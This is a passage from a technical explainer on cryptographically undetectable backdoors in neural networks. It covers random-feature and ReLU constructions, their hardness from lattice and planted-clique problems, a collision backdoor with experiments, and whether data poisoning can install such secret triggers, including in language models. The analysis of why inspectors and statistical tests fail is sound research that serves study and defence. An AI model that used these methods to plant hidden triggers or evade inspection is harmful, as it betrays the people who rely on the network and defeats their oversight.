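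$$\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle = j_i + \tfrac{1}{2} + e_i$$

where $j_i$ is a whole number and the error $e_i$ is at most some small $\tau$ in size. To make a trigger, the key holder simply adds the key to the input. Each feature then becomes

$$\varphi_i(x + \mathsf{bk}) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i) + 2\pi j_i + \pi + 2\pi e_i\big) \approx -\varphi_i(x).$$

The term $2\pi j_i$ is a whole number of turns, so it has no effect. The term $\pi$ is a half turn, which reverses the sign of every feature and therefore of the score.

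Here is an example with three features, with angles measured in turns:

| Output weight | Angle for $x$ | Feature | $\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle$ | Angle for $x + \mathsf{bk}$ | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.809 | 1.51 | 1.61 | −0.771 |
| −1 | 0.35 | −0.588 | −0.49 | −0.14 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.309 | 2.50 | 3.30 | −0.309 |

The score goes from 2.51 to −2.49. It would have been exactly −2.51 if the first two inner products had not been off by 0.01. In general, the new score differs from $-S(x)$ by at most $2\pi\tau\sum_i|w_i|$, which is 0.25 in the example. The trigger works on every input whose score is further from zero than this limit.

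The network applies the same formula to a trigger as to any other input. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one has no separate circuit that checks for triggers, so an inspector who looks for a suspicious component will find none.

The key has about $k = d^{\varepsilon}$ non-zero coordinates, where the trainer can choose any small $\varepsilon$, and the security proof requires the key's length $\gamma$ to be at least about $2\sqrt{k}$. For a colour image of 150,528 numbers, a key with $k = 512$ changes 0.34% of the numbers and has a length of about 45.

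### Slicing the bell curve

With honest weights, $\langle g, \mathsf{bk}\rangle$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 45, the values spread over well over a hundred whole numbers, and their fractional parts are almost perfectly uniform. The dishonest trainer keeps the overall shape of this bell curve but uses only thin slices of it, one around each half-integer. Write $t$ for the component of $g$ in the direction of the key, so that $\langle g, \mathsf{bk}\rangle = \gamma t$. Its density is proportional to

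$$e^{-t^2/2}\;\sum_{j}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\gamma t - j - \frac{1}{2})^2}{2\beta^2}\Big)$$

where $j$ runs over the whole numbers. The first factor is the ordinary bell curve, and the sum is a comb of narrow peaks whose width depends on $\beta$. In every other direction the weights are ordinary Gaussian numbers. The cloud of weight vectors therefore consists of thin parallel layers, a distance of $1/\gamma$ apart, and researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

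Finding these layers is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs $(y, z)$, where $y$ is a vector of $k$ standard Gaussian numbers. Either every $z$ is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, or there is a secret unit vector $s$ such that

$$z = \gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e \pmod 1$$

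with a little Gaussian noise $e$ of standard deviation $\beta$. The solver has to decide which.

Suppose that some efficient test could tell backdoored networks from clean ones. A CLWE solver could then use it as follows:

1. Keep only the pairs whose $z$ is very close to 1/2. If $z$ has nothing to do with $y$, the remaining vectors are plain Gaussian. If there is a secret, they are the ones for which $\gamma\langle y, s\rangle$ is close to a half-integer, so they lie in layers.
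2. Place the $k$ numbers of each remaining vector in the same randomly chosen positions of a longer vector, and fill the other positions with fresh Gaussian numbers.
3. Use the results as the first layer of a network, train the output weights honestly, and run the test on the network.

In the first case the network is clean, and in the second it is backdoored with key $\gamma s$. Any advantage the test has in telling the two apart is therefore also an advantage in solving CLWE, which must be negligible if CLWE is hard. The argument also covers an inspector who has the training data and all the random numbers that went into the network, because the solver has those too.

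### From layers to lattices

The points of any lattice lie in evenly spaced layers. For example, consider the flat grid of all whole-number combinations of $(5, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. The vector $v = (0.2, -0.4)$ has inner product 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so its inner product with every grid point is a whole number. The grid points therefore lie on parallel lines perpendicular to $v$, spaced $1/\|v\| \approx 2.24$ apart. Adding a little noise to every point leaves the points close to their layers. Finding the layers means finding $v$, which is a short vector of a second lattice, called the dual of the first. A plot is enough to find them in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method in hundreds of dimensions.

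Bruna and colleagues proved that any efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in every lattice. Randomly generated CLWE problems, the kind that a hidden backdoor needs, are therefore hard as long as finding such vectors is hard for quantum computers in some lattices.

### Why the usual statistical tests fail

Spectral methods, a common way to look for backdoors, measure how much a set of vectors varies in each direction to find one that stands out. The layers do not make the key's direction stand out, because the variance there is almost exactly 1, the same as in every other direction. The spacing of the layers' centres contributes $\gamma^2/(\gamma^2+\beta^2)$ and their thickness contributes $\beta^2/(\gamma^2+\beta^2)$, which add up to 1. For $\gamma = 45$, the true variance differs from 1 by less than $10^{-17000}$.

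An inspector could instead look for the layers themselves, for example by picking a vector $v$ and averaging $\cos(2\pi\langle g_i, v\rangle)$ over all the weight vectors $g_i$. If $v$ is the key, the average is close to −1 in a backdoored network and close to 0 in a clean one. The test is decisive only for someone who already has the key or a vector very close to it. If $v$ is at distance 1 from the key, the backdoored average differs from the clean one by only about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, and detecting a difference that small would take around $10^{17}$ weight vectors. A key with 100 non-zero coordinates has a length of about 20, and even an inspector who knew which coordinates those were would need more than $10^{128}$ guesses to be sure of coming within 1 of it.

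Many standard methods in statistics and machine learning are statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, known to limited precision. Two groups had already proved that such algorithms need more than polynomially many queries to detect closely related layered distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues take these proofs as further evidence that whole families of tests will fail. The reduction from CLWE covers every efficient algorithm, including those that work with the exact coordinates of individual vectors, which the statistical-query proofs don't cover. However, it requires the noise $\beta$ to be at least one over some polynomial. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with ordinary numerical software and found no evidence of a difference from clean networks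 in a range of statistical tests.

An inspector with unlimited time could find the backdoor by trying every possible key to high precision and checking whether all the inner products are close to half-integers. With 1,000 features and a tolerance of 0.01, a wrong key passes this check with probability about $10^{-1699}$. The weights contain the layers, and only the difficulty of the search hides them, so this backdoor is not statistically undetectable.

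### A version for ReLU networks

Few people use cosine units today. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, are far more common. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and random weights. It hides a direction in which the weights vary more than they would without the backdoor.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret unit vector $v$ with only $k$ non-zero coordinates and draws weight vectors whose variance is 1 in most directions but $1 + \theta$ in the direction of $v$. The key holder adds a multiple $\lambda v$ to the input. The inner product of a weight vector with the altered input then has variance

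$$\|x + \lambda v\|^2 + \theta\,(\langle v, x\rangle + \lambda)^2.$$

A ReLU whose input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ outputs $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ on average, so a larger variance gives a larger average output. Let $x$ have length 10 and be perpendicular to $v$, and let $\lambda = 10$ and $\theta = 3$. The original input produces an average output of 4.0. Adding $\lambda v$ raises this to 5.6 in a clean network and to 8.9 in the backdoored one. The key holder can thus push the output layer above a threshold.

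Detecting the extra variance is a problem called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Suppose there are 100 weight vectors of 10,000 numbers each, and $v$ has 100 non-zero coordinates. In the example, the variance in the secret direction is 4. But with so few vectors in so many dimensions, some direction will have a sample variance of about 121 by chance, so a spectral test can't pick out $v$. Checking coordinates one by one doesn't work either, because the average variance of the 100 affected coordinates is 1.03 and the sampling error on each is 0.14.

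The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from another problem, planted clique. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends. The largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else will have about 20 members. Now someone secretly picks 60 people and makes them all friends with each other. No known polynomial-time method can detect this, and researchers believe that none exists when the planted group is smaller than about the square root of the population, here 100.

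This is a weaker foundation than lattices provide. Planted clique is conjectured to be hard on random instances, but there is no proof that these are as hard as the worst ones. Trying all groups of a suitable small size solves the problem in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is only slightly more than polynomial. Conjectures about sparse PCA also tend to state only that a test's advantage approaches zero as the dimension grows, which is a weaker guarantee than a negligible advantage. In the example above, an inspector who just adds up the squares of all one million weights gains an advantage of about 8%.

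*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. Its clean baseline was the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights.

### How far the construction reaches

Both 2022 constructions leave the hidden layer's random weights unchanged after the trainer draws them. Most real networks also start from random weights, but training then changes all the weights. A small change can ruin the Fourier backdoor. With a key of length 45, the weight vectors lie on parallel planes 0.022 apart. Moving a weight vector by 0.011 in the direction of the key changes its inner product with the key from a half-integer to a whole number, and adding the key to the input then leaves that feature unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept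 and leave open whether a backdoor of this type could survive further training.

Within its narrow setting, the result holds even if a bank demands a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Snoogle could supply a valid proof and still deliver a backdoor, unless the proof also covers where the random numbers came from.

Snoogle would have trouble selling access to this backdoor, though. Every trigger is the original input plus the same key, so a customer or the bank could recover the key by subtracting one original input from its triggered version. The bank could then compute the key's inner product with every weight vector, and a thousand near-half-integers in a row would leave no doubt that Snoogle had planted a backdoor. The signature backdoor, by contrast, is non-replicable but visible in the weights.

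### An attacker without the key does better

Bogdanov and colleagues credit the cryptographers Christ and Gunn with a more fundamental objection. An attacker without the key can fool this network with a smaller change than the key holder needs. The backdoor strength is therefore below one, the value at which the two would do equally well.

The similarity formula shows how this can happen. If an input is moved by a distance of 1 in a random direction, its new score, averaged over all directions, is about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ times the old one. In a wide network, the new score is therefore about as likely to be positive as negative, and an attacker who tries ten such moves has about a 99.9% chance of changing the answer. The key holder, whose key has a length of 45, moves the input 45 times as far. Rescaling the inputs doesn't help, because it changes both distances by the same factor. The trainer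 can't use a shorter key either, because the proof of undetectability requires a length of at least about $2\sqrt{k}$, and $k$ has to be large for the lattice problem to be hard.

The distance of $\sqrt{d}$ that Goldwasser and colleagues compared their triggers with is only an upper limit on the typical distance to the boundary, and in this network the boundary is much closer. The key still has some value, because it works at the first attempt, without any access to the network, on every input with a clear score. The proof of undetectability also stands. But the objection shows that the network is not safe from people without the key, so this construction can imply much less about robustness certificates.

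### How firm the lattice assumption is

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 do not appear to affect lattices. The companies' statement does not name the mathematics involved, but it says that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, rely on different principles that do not share the weaknesses. Several of those standards use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic properties that make them faster to work with. An efficient method for finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices would also work on structured ones, so weaknesses that do not affect the standards should not include such a method.

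The reverse does not hold, so Anthropic's separate attack on structured lattices does not affect CLWE. According to CIRG, that attack takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$ when the number of structured components is fixed and the size $n$ of each one grows. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack gives an advantage only at sizes far beyond the 256 to 1,024 in current use. CIRG adds that other results in the same collection strengthen the theoretical foundations of cryptography based on unstructured lattices. It also mentions slightly faster classical attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these too target structured lattices.

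The proof that CLWE is hard has become somewhat stronger since 2021. The original reduction produces a quantum algorithm, so it supports the hardness of CLWE only if lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. As Collins and colleagues recount, Neekon Vafa and colleagues later found a simpler reduction from the ordinary learning with errors problem (LWE), the basis of much of lattice cryptography. It shows that CLWE is hard even if lattice problems are hard only for classical computers.

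None of this is certain. In 2024 a researcher announced an efficient quantum algorithm for important cases of LWE. The blog post *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* reports that the claim failed within days, after two people independently found a bug in the ninth step that the author could not fix. The post had initially called the announcement unsurprising, because lattice systems had not been analyzed nearly enough to justify confidence in them. A later claim of a quantum attack that would have reached LWE seems to have failed too, judging by the title of a post by fprox, *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, which has been updated to include the answer "No!".

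For a particular network, the size of the key matters more than any of these announcements. The proof relies on a lattice problem in $k$ dimensions, where $k$ is the number of inputs that the key changes. The smallest of NIST's lattice-based encryption standards works in 512 dimensions, and an image has enough inputs for a key of that size. But with 10,000 inputs and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the key changes only ten numbers, and a ten-dimensional lattice problem is easy. An inspector would still have to find which ten of the 10,000 inputs matter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this is hard.

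## Backdoors that unlimited inspection cannot detect

The random-feature backdoor of 2022 is hidden only from efficient inspectors and works only in networks with one hidden layer, and an attacker without the key can outdo the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues removed all three limitations in a paper published at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2026. Their backdoor can be planted in deep networks, and no test can detect it with more than a small advantage, however long the test runs. Under standard assumptions about lattices, the key holder also does exponentially better than any efficient attacker without the key. The tradeoff is that the key gives narrower control over the network.

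### Two inputs, one output

The backdoors described so far make a small change to the input cause a large change in the output. This one makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. Write $M$ for a network that turns $n$ integers into a list of numbers ($n$ now counts inputs). Two distinct inputs $x$ and $x'$ are $\delta$-colliding if

$$\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \delta.$$

The backdoor key is a vector $z$ with $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. When the key holder adds $z$ to any input $x$, every coordinate changes and the input moves a distance of $\sqrt{n}$, but the network's output hardly changes.

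Collisions matter when people use a network's outputs to compare inputs. Suppose the bank buys a network from Snoogle that turns a scan of a document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the document. The bank stores only the embedding and uses it later to check whether anyone has altered the document. Someone with the key could alter the scan in a way that still passes the check.

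But the key holder can alter an input only by adding a multiple of one noise-like pattern, $z$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, adding $z$ shifts each pixel by one level, which nobody would see. Adding $50z$ is plainly visible and still gives a very close collision, provided the pixel values stay within the permitted range. The key holder cannot make one person's photograph match another's, and one could object that a good image network should ignore noise patterns. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether similar methods could give a dishonest trainer stronger control.

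### Three constraints on the network

The construction applies to networks of the form $M(x) = g(Ax)$. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. The entries of $A$ are independent standard Gaussians, and training never changes them. A 1984 result by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss makes this a reasonable way to compress data. For any set of points chosen without looking at $A$, such a matrix approximately preserves all the distances between them, up to a common scale, provided that $m$ is at least some multiple of the logarithm of the number of points.

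The remaining layers, which together compute $g$, must neither stretch nor shrink distances much:

$$\alpha\|u - v\| \;\le\; \|g(u) - g(v)\| \;\le\; \beta\|u - v\|.$$

The upper bound is an ordinary Lipschitz bound, which some developers already impose to make networks more robust. The lower bound is more restrictive. It excludes the standard ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0, but allows the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01. It also excludes any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs. The theorem therefore does not cover the bank's loan classifier, which has to reduce its inputs to a single yes or no.

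Finally, the inputs must be integers between $-B$ and $B$. Without this constraint, anyone could find exact collisions. Since $A$ has fewer rows than columns, simple linear algebra gives a non-zero vector $v$ with $Av = 0$, so $x$ and $x+v$ collide. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) shows that both parts of the constraint are necessary. If inputs only had to be small, an attacker could shrink $v$ until it fitted within the bound, and if they only had to be integers, the attacker could enlarge $v$ until rounding it made little difference. Digital images satisfy both conditions.

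### A matrix with a planted solution

The dishonest trainer changes only the random numbers in $A$. The trainer picks $z$ uniformly from the $2^n$ sign vectors and then draws each row $a_i$ from the usual Gaussian distribution, conditioned on

$$|\langle a_i, z\rangle| \le \kappa\sqrt{n}.$$

For an honest row, this inner product has standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$, so a tiny $\kappa$ means the terms cancel almost perfectly. Since $A(x+z) = Ax + Az$ and $Az$ is tiny, the rest of the network receives nearly the same numbers for $x$ and $x+z$.

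A direction in which all the weights cancel does not stand out, because every matrix with fewer rows than columns has many of them. With $n = 10{,}000$ columns and $m = 100$ rows, the vectors that $A$ sends exactly to zero form a space of 9,900 dimensions. The key lies extremely close to this space, and its only unusual feature is that all its coordinates are $+1$ or $-1$.

A counting argument suggests that honest matrices also have such sign vectors. The matrix maps each of the $2^n$ sign vectors to a point with $m$ coordinates, each typically of size $\sqrt{n}$. Dividing the range of each coordinate into $2^{n/m}$ intervals gives $2^n$ cells, about one per sign vector. Some sign vectors should therefore land in a cell of that size around zero, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about $2^{-n/m}$.

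Let $N(A)$ be the number of sign vectors that satisfy the condition for every row of $A$, and let $q$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies within $\kappa$ of zero. An honest matrix has $\mathbf{E}[N] = 2^n q^m$ solutions on average, which is about $2^m$ when $\kappa = 2.5 \cdot 2^{-n/m}$.

The solution count also describes exactly how the backdoor distorts the distribution of matrices. For a given $z$, the conditioning keeps a fraction $q^m$ of the honest distribution and scales it up by $1/q^m$. Averaging over all possible keys gives the backdoored density $\rho_1$ in terms of the honest density $\rho_0$:

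$$\rho_1(A) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{z\,\text{solves}\,A}\frac{\rho_0(A)}{q^m} = \rho_0(A)\,\frac{N(A)}{\mathbf{E}[N]}.$$

A matrix with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to come from the dishonest trainer, relative to its honest probability. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the two distributions would be identical. The total variation distance therefore depends on how much the number varies:

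$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_1,\rho_0) = \tfrac12\,\mathbf{E}\left|\frac{N}{\mathbf{E}[N]} - 1\right| \;\le\; \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{\mathbf{E}[N^2]}{\mathbf{E}[N]^2} - 1}$$

where the averages run over honest matrices and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. For example, if half of all matrices had 90 solutions and the other half had 110, the ratio under the root would be 1.01 and the distance 0.05.

### Counting pairs of solutions

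It remains to bound $\mathbf{E}[N^2]$, the expected number of pairs of sign vectors that both solve the same matrix. If the event that one vector solves the matrix were independent of the event that the other does, for every pair, the ratio would be exactly 1. The two events are nearly independent in standard cryptographic constructions, which use whole numbers that wrap around at some limit. A neural network uses real numbers, and similar inputs give similar outputs, so the events are correlated.

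Take two sign vectors, and let $r$ be the number of places where they agree minus the number where they disagree, divided by $n$. Their inner products with a random row then have correlation $r$. If one inner product is close to zero, this raises the probability that the other is too, by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Over $m$ independent rows, the factor is at most

$$(1-r^2)^{-m/2} \approx 1 + \frac{m r^2}{2}.$$

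For two random sign vectors, $r^2$ is $1/n$ on average, so the typical factor is about $1 + m/(2n)$. Pairs that agree almost everywhere have a much larger factor but are so rare that they contribute little. Most of the variation comes from pairs that agree in about half their places, because nearly all pairs are of that kind. A full proof has to cover every case, and Bogdanov and colleagues lose a logarithmic factor in doing so:

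$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} = O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{n}\log\tfrac{n}{m} + e^{-\Omega(m)}}\right).$$

$\Omega(m)$ means at least some constant multiple of $m$, so if $m$ grows, but more slowly than $n$, the distance approaches zero.

After drawing $A$, the dishonest trainer trains the rest of the network exactly as the client asked. Identical processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the same bound applies to the finished network, including all its weights, and limits any loss of accuracy.

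### The small advantage that remains

A simple test that comes close to the limit is to sum the squares of all the first-layer weights. For an honest matrix, this sum averages $mn$. A backdoored row has almost no component in the direction of $z$, so it behaves like a random vector with $n-1$ dimensions instead of $n$, and the average sum drops to about $m(n-1)$.

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the averages are 1,000,000 and 999,900. The difference of 100 is hard to detect because the total has a standard deviation of about 1,414 across matrices. An inspector who flags every total below 999,950 gains an advantage of about 3%. To leading order, the second-moment calculation limits any test to about 3.5%, so more computing power would hardly help. The advantage is still not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only like $\sqrt{m/n}$ as the network grows.

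### Why nobody else can find the key

With a single row, finding a solution means choosing a sign for each of $n$ random numbers so that they add up to almost zero, or equivalently, splitting the numbers into two groups with nearly equal totals. Some choice of signs brings the total down to around $2^{-n}$. In 1982, Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp proposed repeatedly replacing the two largest numbers with their difference. This is still the best efficient method known, but it only reaches $2^{-\Theta(\log^2 n)}$, which is far larger than $2^{-n}$.

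With more rows, the best efficient algorithms reach a $\kappa$ of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, while solutions exist for $\kappa$ as small as about $2^{-n/m}$. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, these two bounds are about 0.1 and $10^{-30}$.

The 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues connects this gap to CLWE, the lattice-based problem behind the random-feature backdoor. In matrix form, the solver receives $A$ and must decide whether a list $t$ of $n$ numbers is random or consists of the fractional parts of $s^{\top}A + e^{\top}$, where $s$ is secret and $e$ is a little noise. Suppose someone can find a non-zero vector $x$ of small integers for which $Ax$ is tiny. If there is a secret, then

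$$\langle t, x\rangle = \langle s, Ax\rangle + \langle e, x\rangle \pmod 1.$$

Both terms on the right are small, so $\langle t,x\rangle$ is close to a whole number. If $t$ is random instead, the fractional part of $\langle t,x\rangle$ is random too. A method for finding collisions would therefore solve CLWE. The argument works only if the entries of $x$ are integers, because multiplying by a fraction would scramble the fractional parts.

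*Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) gives a nearly tight result by reducing directly from lattice problems. The reduction takes any lattice and draws $n$ random points, spread widely enough that their positions within the lattice's repeating cell are almost uniform. The coordinates of those positions form the columns of a random matrix. If someone can choose signs that make the columns nearly cancel, adding the original points with the same signs gives a point very close to a lattice point. That lattice point is shorter than the vectors that originally described the lattice. An efficient way to find such signs for random matrices would therefore help find short vectors in every lattice. So if lattice problems are hard and $n$ is large enough compared with $m$, no efficient algorithm can do much better than $\sqrt{m/n}$. Like the proof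 that CLWE is hard, this one concerns arbitrary lattices, so the new quantum attack on structured lattices does not affect it.

One gap remains in the argument. The hardness results concern honest matrices, but the attacker has a backdoored one. With a total variation distance of 0.03, an attacker could in principle succeed on 3% of backdoored matrices and never on an honest one. The second-moment bound rules this out, because for any attacker

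$$\Pr_{\text{honest}}[\text{success}] \;\ge\; \Pr_{\text{backdoored}}[\text{success}]^2 \cdot \frac{\mathbf{E}[N]^2}{\mathbf{E}[N^2]}.$$

The last factor is close to 1. An attacker who succeeded on one in a thousand backdoored matrices would succeed on at least about one in a million honest ones. If no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of success on honest matrices, then none does on backdoored ones.

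### How strong the backdoor is

Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength by comparing the best collision that an efficient attacker can find with the worst one that the key produces:

$$\mathrm{bs}(M; z) = \frac{\displaystyle\min_{\text{efficient Adv}(M)\to(x,x')}\|M(x') - M(x)\|}{\displaystyle\max_{x}\|M(x+z) - M(x)\|}.$$

In the denominator, $Az$ has length at most $\kappa\sqrt{mn}$, and the later layers stretch this by at most $\beta$. In the numerator, the later layers shrink distances by at most a factor of $\alpha$, so a close collision in the whole network requires a close collision in the first layer, which is hard to find. The strength is therefore at least about

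$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

up to constants and a factor of $m^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. The table below applies these formulas to 10,000 inputs, omitting constants and logarithms and assuming that the later layers preserve distances exactly.

| Rows $m$ | Compression $n/m$ | Statistical distance $\sqrt{m/n}$ | Backdoor strength |
|---|---|---|---|
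| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | $10^{27}$ |
| 500 | 20 | 0.22 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.3 |

In the first row, $2^{n/m}$ is $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, so each coordinate of $Az$ is around $10^{-28}$, compared with about 100 for a random sign vector. Ordinary 32-bit weights cannot represent such an exact cancellation, since their rounding errors would add up to about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ in each coordinate. Even with this rounding, the key would produce collisions several hundred thousand times closer than those from the simplest attack, which changes a single input by 1 and moves $Ax$ by about 10.

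A strong backdoor needs heavy compression, but the hardness proof needs many rows because it relies on lattices with $m$ dimensions. Computers can already find short vectors in 100-dimensional lattices, so the first row of the table illustrates the scaling but does not describe a secure network. Larger inputs ease this conflict, since a colour image of 150,528 numbers allows the same hundredfold compression with about 1,500 rows.

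Depth also weakens the guarantee. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 can shrink distances by a factor of 100, and each layer's weights can add further distortion. With ten layers, even if the weights add no distortion, the guaranteed strength in the first row drops from $10^{27}$ to about $10^7$. With fourteen layers it falls below 1. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every layer shrinks the distance between an attacker's pair as much as possible. For large networks with $m = \sqrt{n}$ rows and $n^{1/4}$ layers, the guaranteed strength still grows exponentially with $m$.

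### Honest networks contain the same collisions

The second-moment bound has a consequence for networks that nobody has tampered with. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that an honest matrix has no solution at all is at most

$$\Pr[N = 0] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbf{E}[N^2]}{\mathbf{E}[N]^2} - 1.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the leading term $m/(2n)$ is 0.5%, so at least about 99.5% of honest matrices have a sign vector that works as well as Snoogle's key. Adding that vector to any input gives a collision. With $\kappa = 2.5 \cdot 2^{-n/m}$, an average matrix has about $10^{30}$ such vectors among the $2^{10000}$ possible sign vectors, so a random guess finds one with probability about $2^{-9900}$. By the lattice argument, no efficient search does substantially better as the networks grow.

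The dishonest trainer has therefore arranged to know about a weakness that would almost certainly exist in an honest network too. This is why unlimited computing power does not help the inspector. In the random-feature network, an exhaustive search that found the key would prove that Snoogle had planted it. Here, the same search would find suitable vectors in nearly every honest network, so almost none of them could be proved free of such collisions.

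### Experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the construction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. They trained on 60,000 images and tested on 10,000. A frozen first layer reduced each image's 784 pixel values to 256 numbers, and an extra penalty during training kept the later layers nearly distance-preserving. The network produced embeddings instead of classifications, because a final layer with ten outputs would have compressed the data again.

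A linear classifier applied to the embeddings labelled about 89% of the test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models on the raw images. To make the backdoor visible, the researchers added a scaled-up $z$. They first had to make the images greyer so that every pixel stayed in range, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, an ankle boot and its visibly altered copy had much closer embeddings than two different ankle boots.

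The experiment shows that a network can satisfy the three constraints and still be useful, but it provides little evidence about undetectability. The researchers did not estimate the total variation distance for this network. With 784 inputs and 256 rows, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 and the formula for backdoor strength gives about 0.02, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size.

They also checked how well known algorithms find collisions in a single layer with 100 inputs. One method chose the column of $A$ with the smallest norm. Another went through the columns in turn and chose each sign to keep the running total small, and a third rounded a random solution of $Ax = 0$ to signs. The researchers ran each of the last two methods 100 times and kept the best result. On a common scale, the resulting sizes of $Az$ were:

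| Rows | Planted key | Smallest column | Sign by sign | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The key beat the best search by a factor of 200 million to 400 million. However, these tests used a $\kappa$ of about $10^{-9}$, far below $2^{-n/m}$. With ten rows, an honest matrix would have only about $10^{-61}$ solutions on average, so an inspector with unlimited time could recognise the backdoor with near certainty. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient inspectors still could not, but they have no proof.

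If $\kappa$ is too small, the planted key can stand out enough from every other integer vector for LLL, a standard lattice-reduction algorithm that searches for short vectors, to recover it. In tests with up to 50 inputs and 3.3 times as many inputs as rows, LLL failed as long as $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. The researchers expect rounding errors to defeat LLL on larger matrices whatever the value of $\kappa$, but an attacker can reduce those errors by computing with more digits. They also applied a standard normality test to each row of a backdoored matrix and found nothing unusual, which is unsurprising because the backdoor barely affects the distribution of the numbers within a single row.

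### The key as proof of ownership

A trainer could also use the key honestly, to prove who made a network. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone who can query the network can check it by comparing the outputs on $z$ and on the all-zero input, without seeing the weights. Nobody else can efficiently find a vector that passes this check, even with full access to the network. The backdoor itself serves as the mark of authorship, so marking the network doesn't change its behaviour any further.

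Revealing $z$ works as proof only once, since anyone who sees it can then make the same claim. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer prove they know a suitable vector without disclosing it. Selling access to the backdoor would also expose $z$, because every altered input is the original plus a multiple of $z$. The random-feature backdoor has the same problem.

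## Whether realistic training could produce such a network

In every construction so far, a dishonest trainer puts a secret into the network. The secret can enter through the training labels, the choice of training inputs, the random numbers used in training, or weights that someone writes directly. Most published attacks on language models use only the labels, and honest training involves no secret. Whether such networks could arise in practice therefore depends on what can be inserted through each of these routes.

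### How a secret enters a network

| Construction | Channel |
|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | Weights written directly |
| Backdoor in an obfuscated network | Weights written directly, then scrambled |
| Random-feature and ReLU backdoors of 2022 | Random numbers for the first layer |
| Colliding inputs of Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers for the first layer |
| Backdoor in noise-added image classifiers | Changes to finished weights |
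| Ordinary data poisoning | Labels of training examples |

All the constructions with a cryptographic guarantee use the weights or the random numbers. Researchers also wrote weights directly to build language models with cryptographically locked behaviour, in 2024 and again in October 2026. *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) reported the later work. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists two more channels. A secret can arrive with the input each time the network runs, or the network can consult an outside service that holds it. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gets cryptographic hardness from specially chosen training inputs, although no theorem rules one out.

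### Installing a rule means learning it

To poison a network, an attacker adds training inputs that contain a trigger, labels them with the malicious answer, and relies on training to generalise from these examples. Let $V(x) = 1$ if $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. If $V$ only checks whether the text contains a particular odd word, a defender who discovers the word can block it. But if $V$ is as hard to work out as a signing key, blocking one trigger does not stop the attack, because the attacker can always make another.

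Kaneko proved that poisoned labels cannot install a rule of the second sort. Suppose that $V$ influences training only through a sample of labelled inputs drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$S = \{(x_1, V(x_1)), \dots, (x_m, V(x_m))\}.$$

Everything else about the procedure, including its random numbers, is independent of $V$. Let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if the backdoor in model $M$ fires on input $x$, which anyone can check by running the model. Now define

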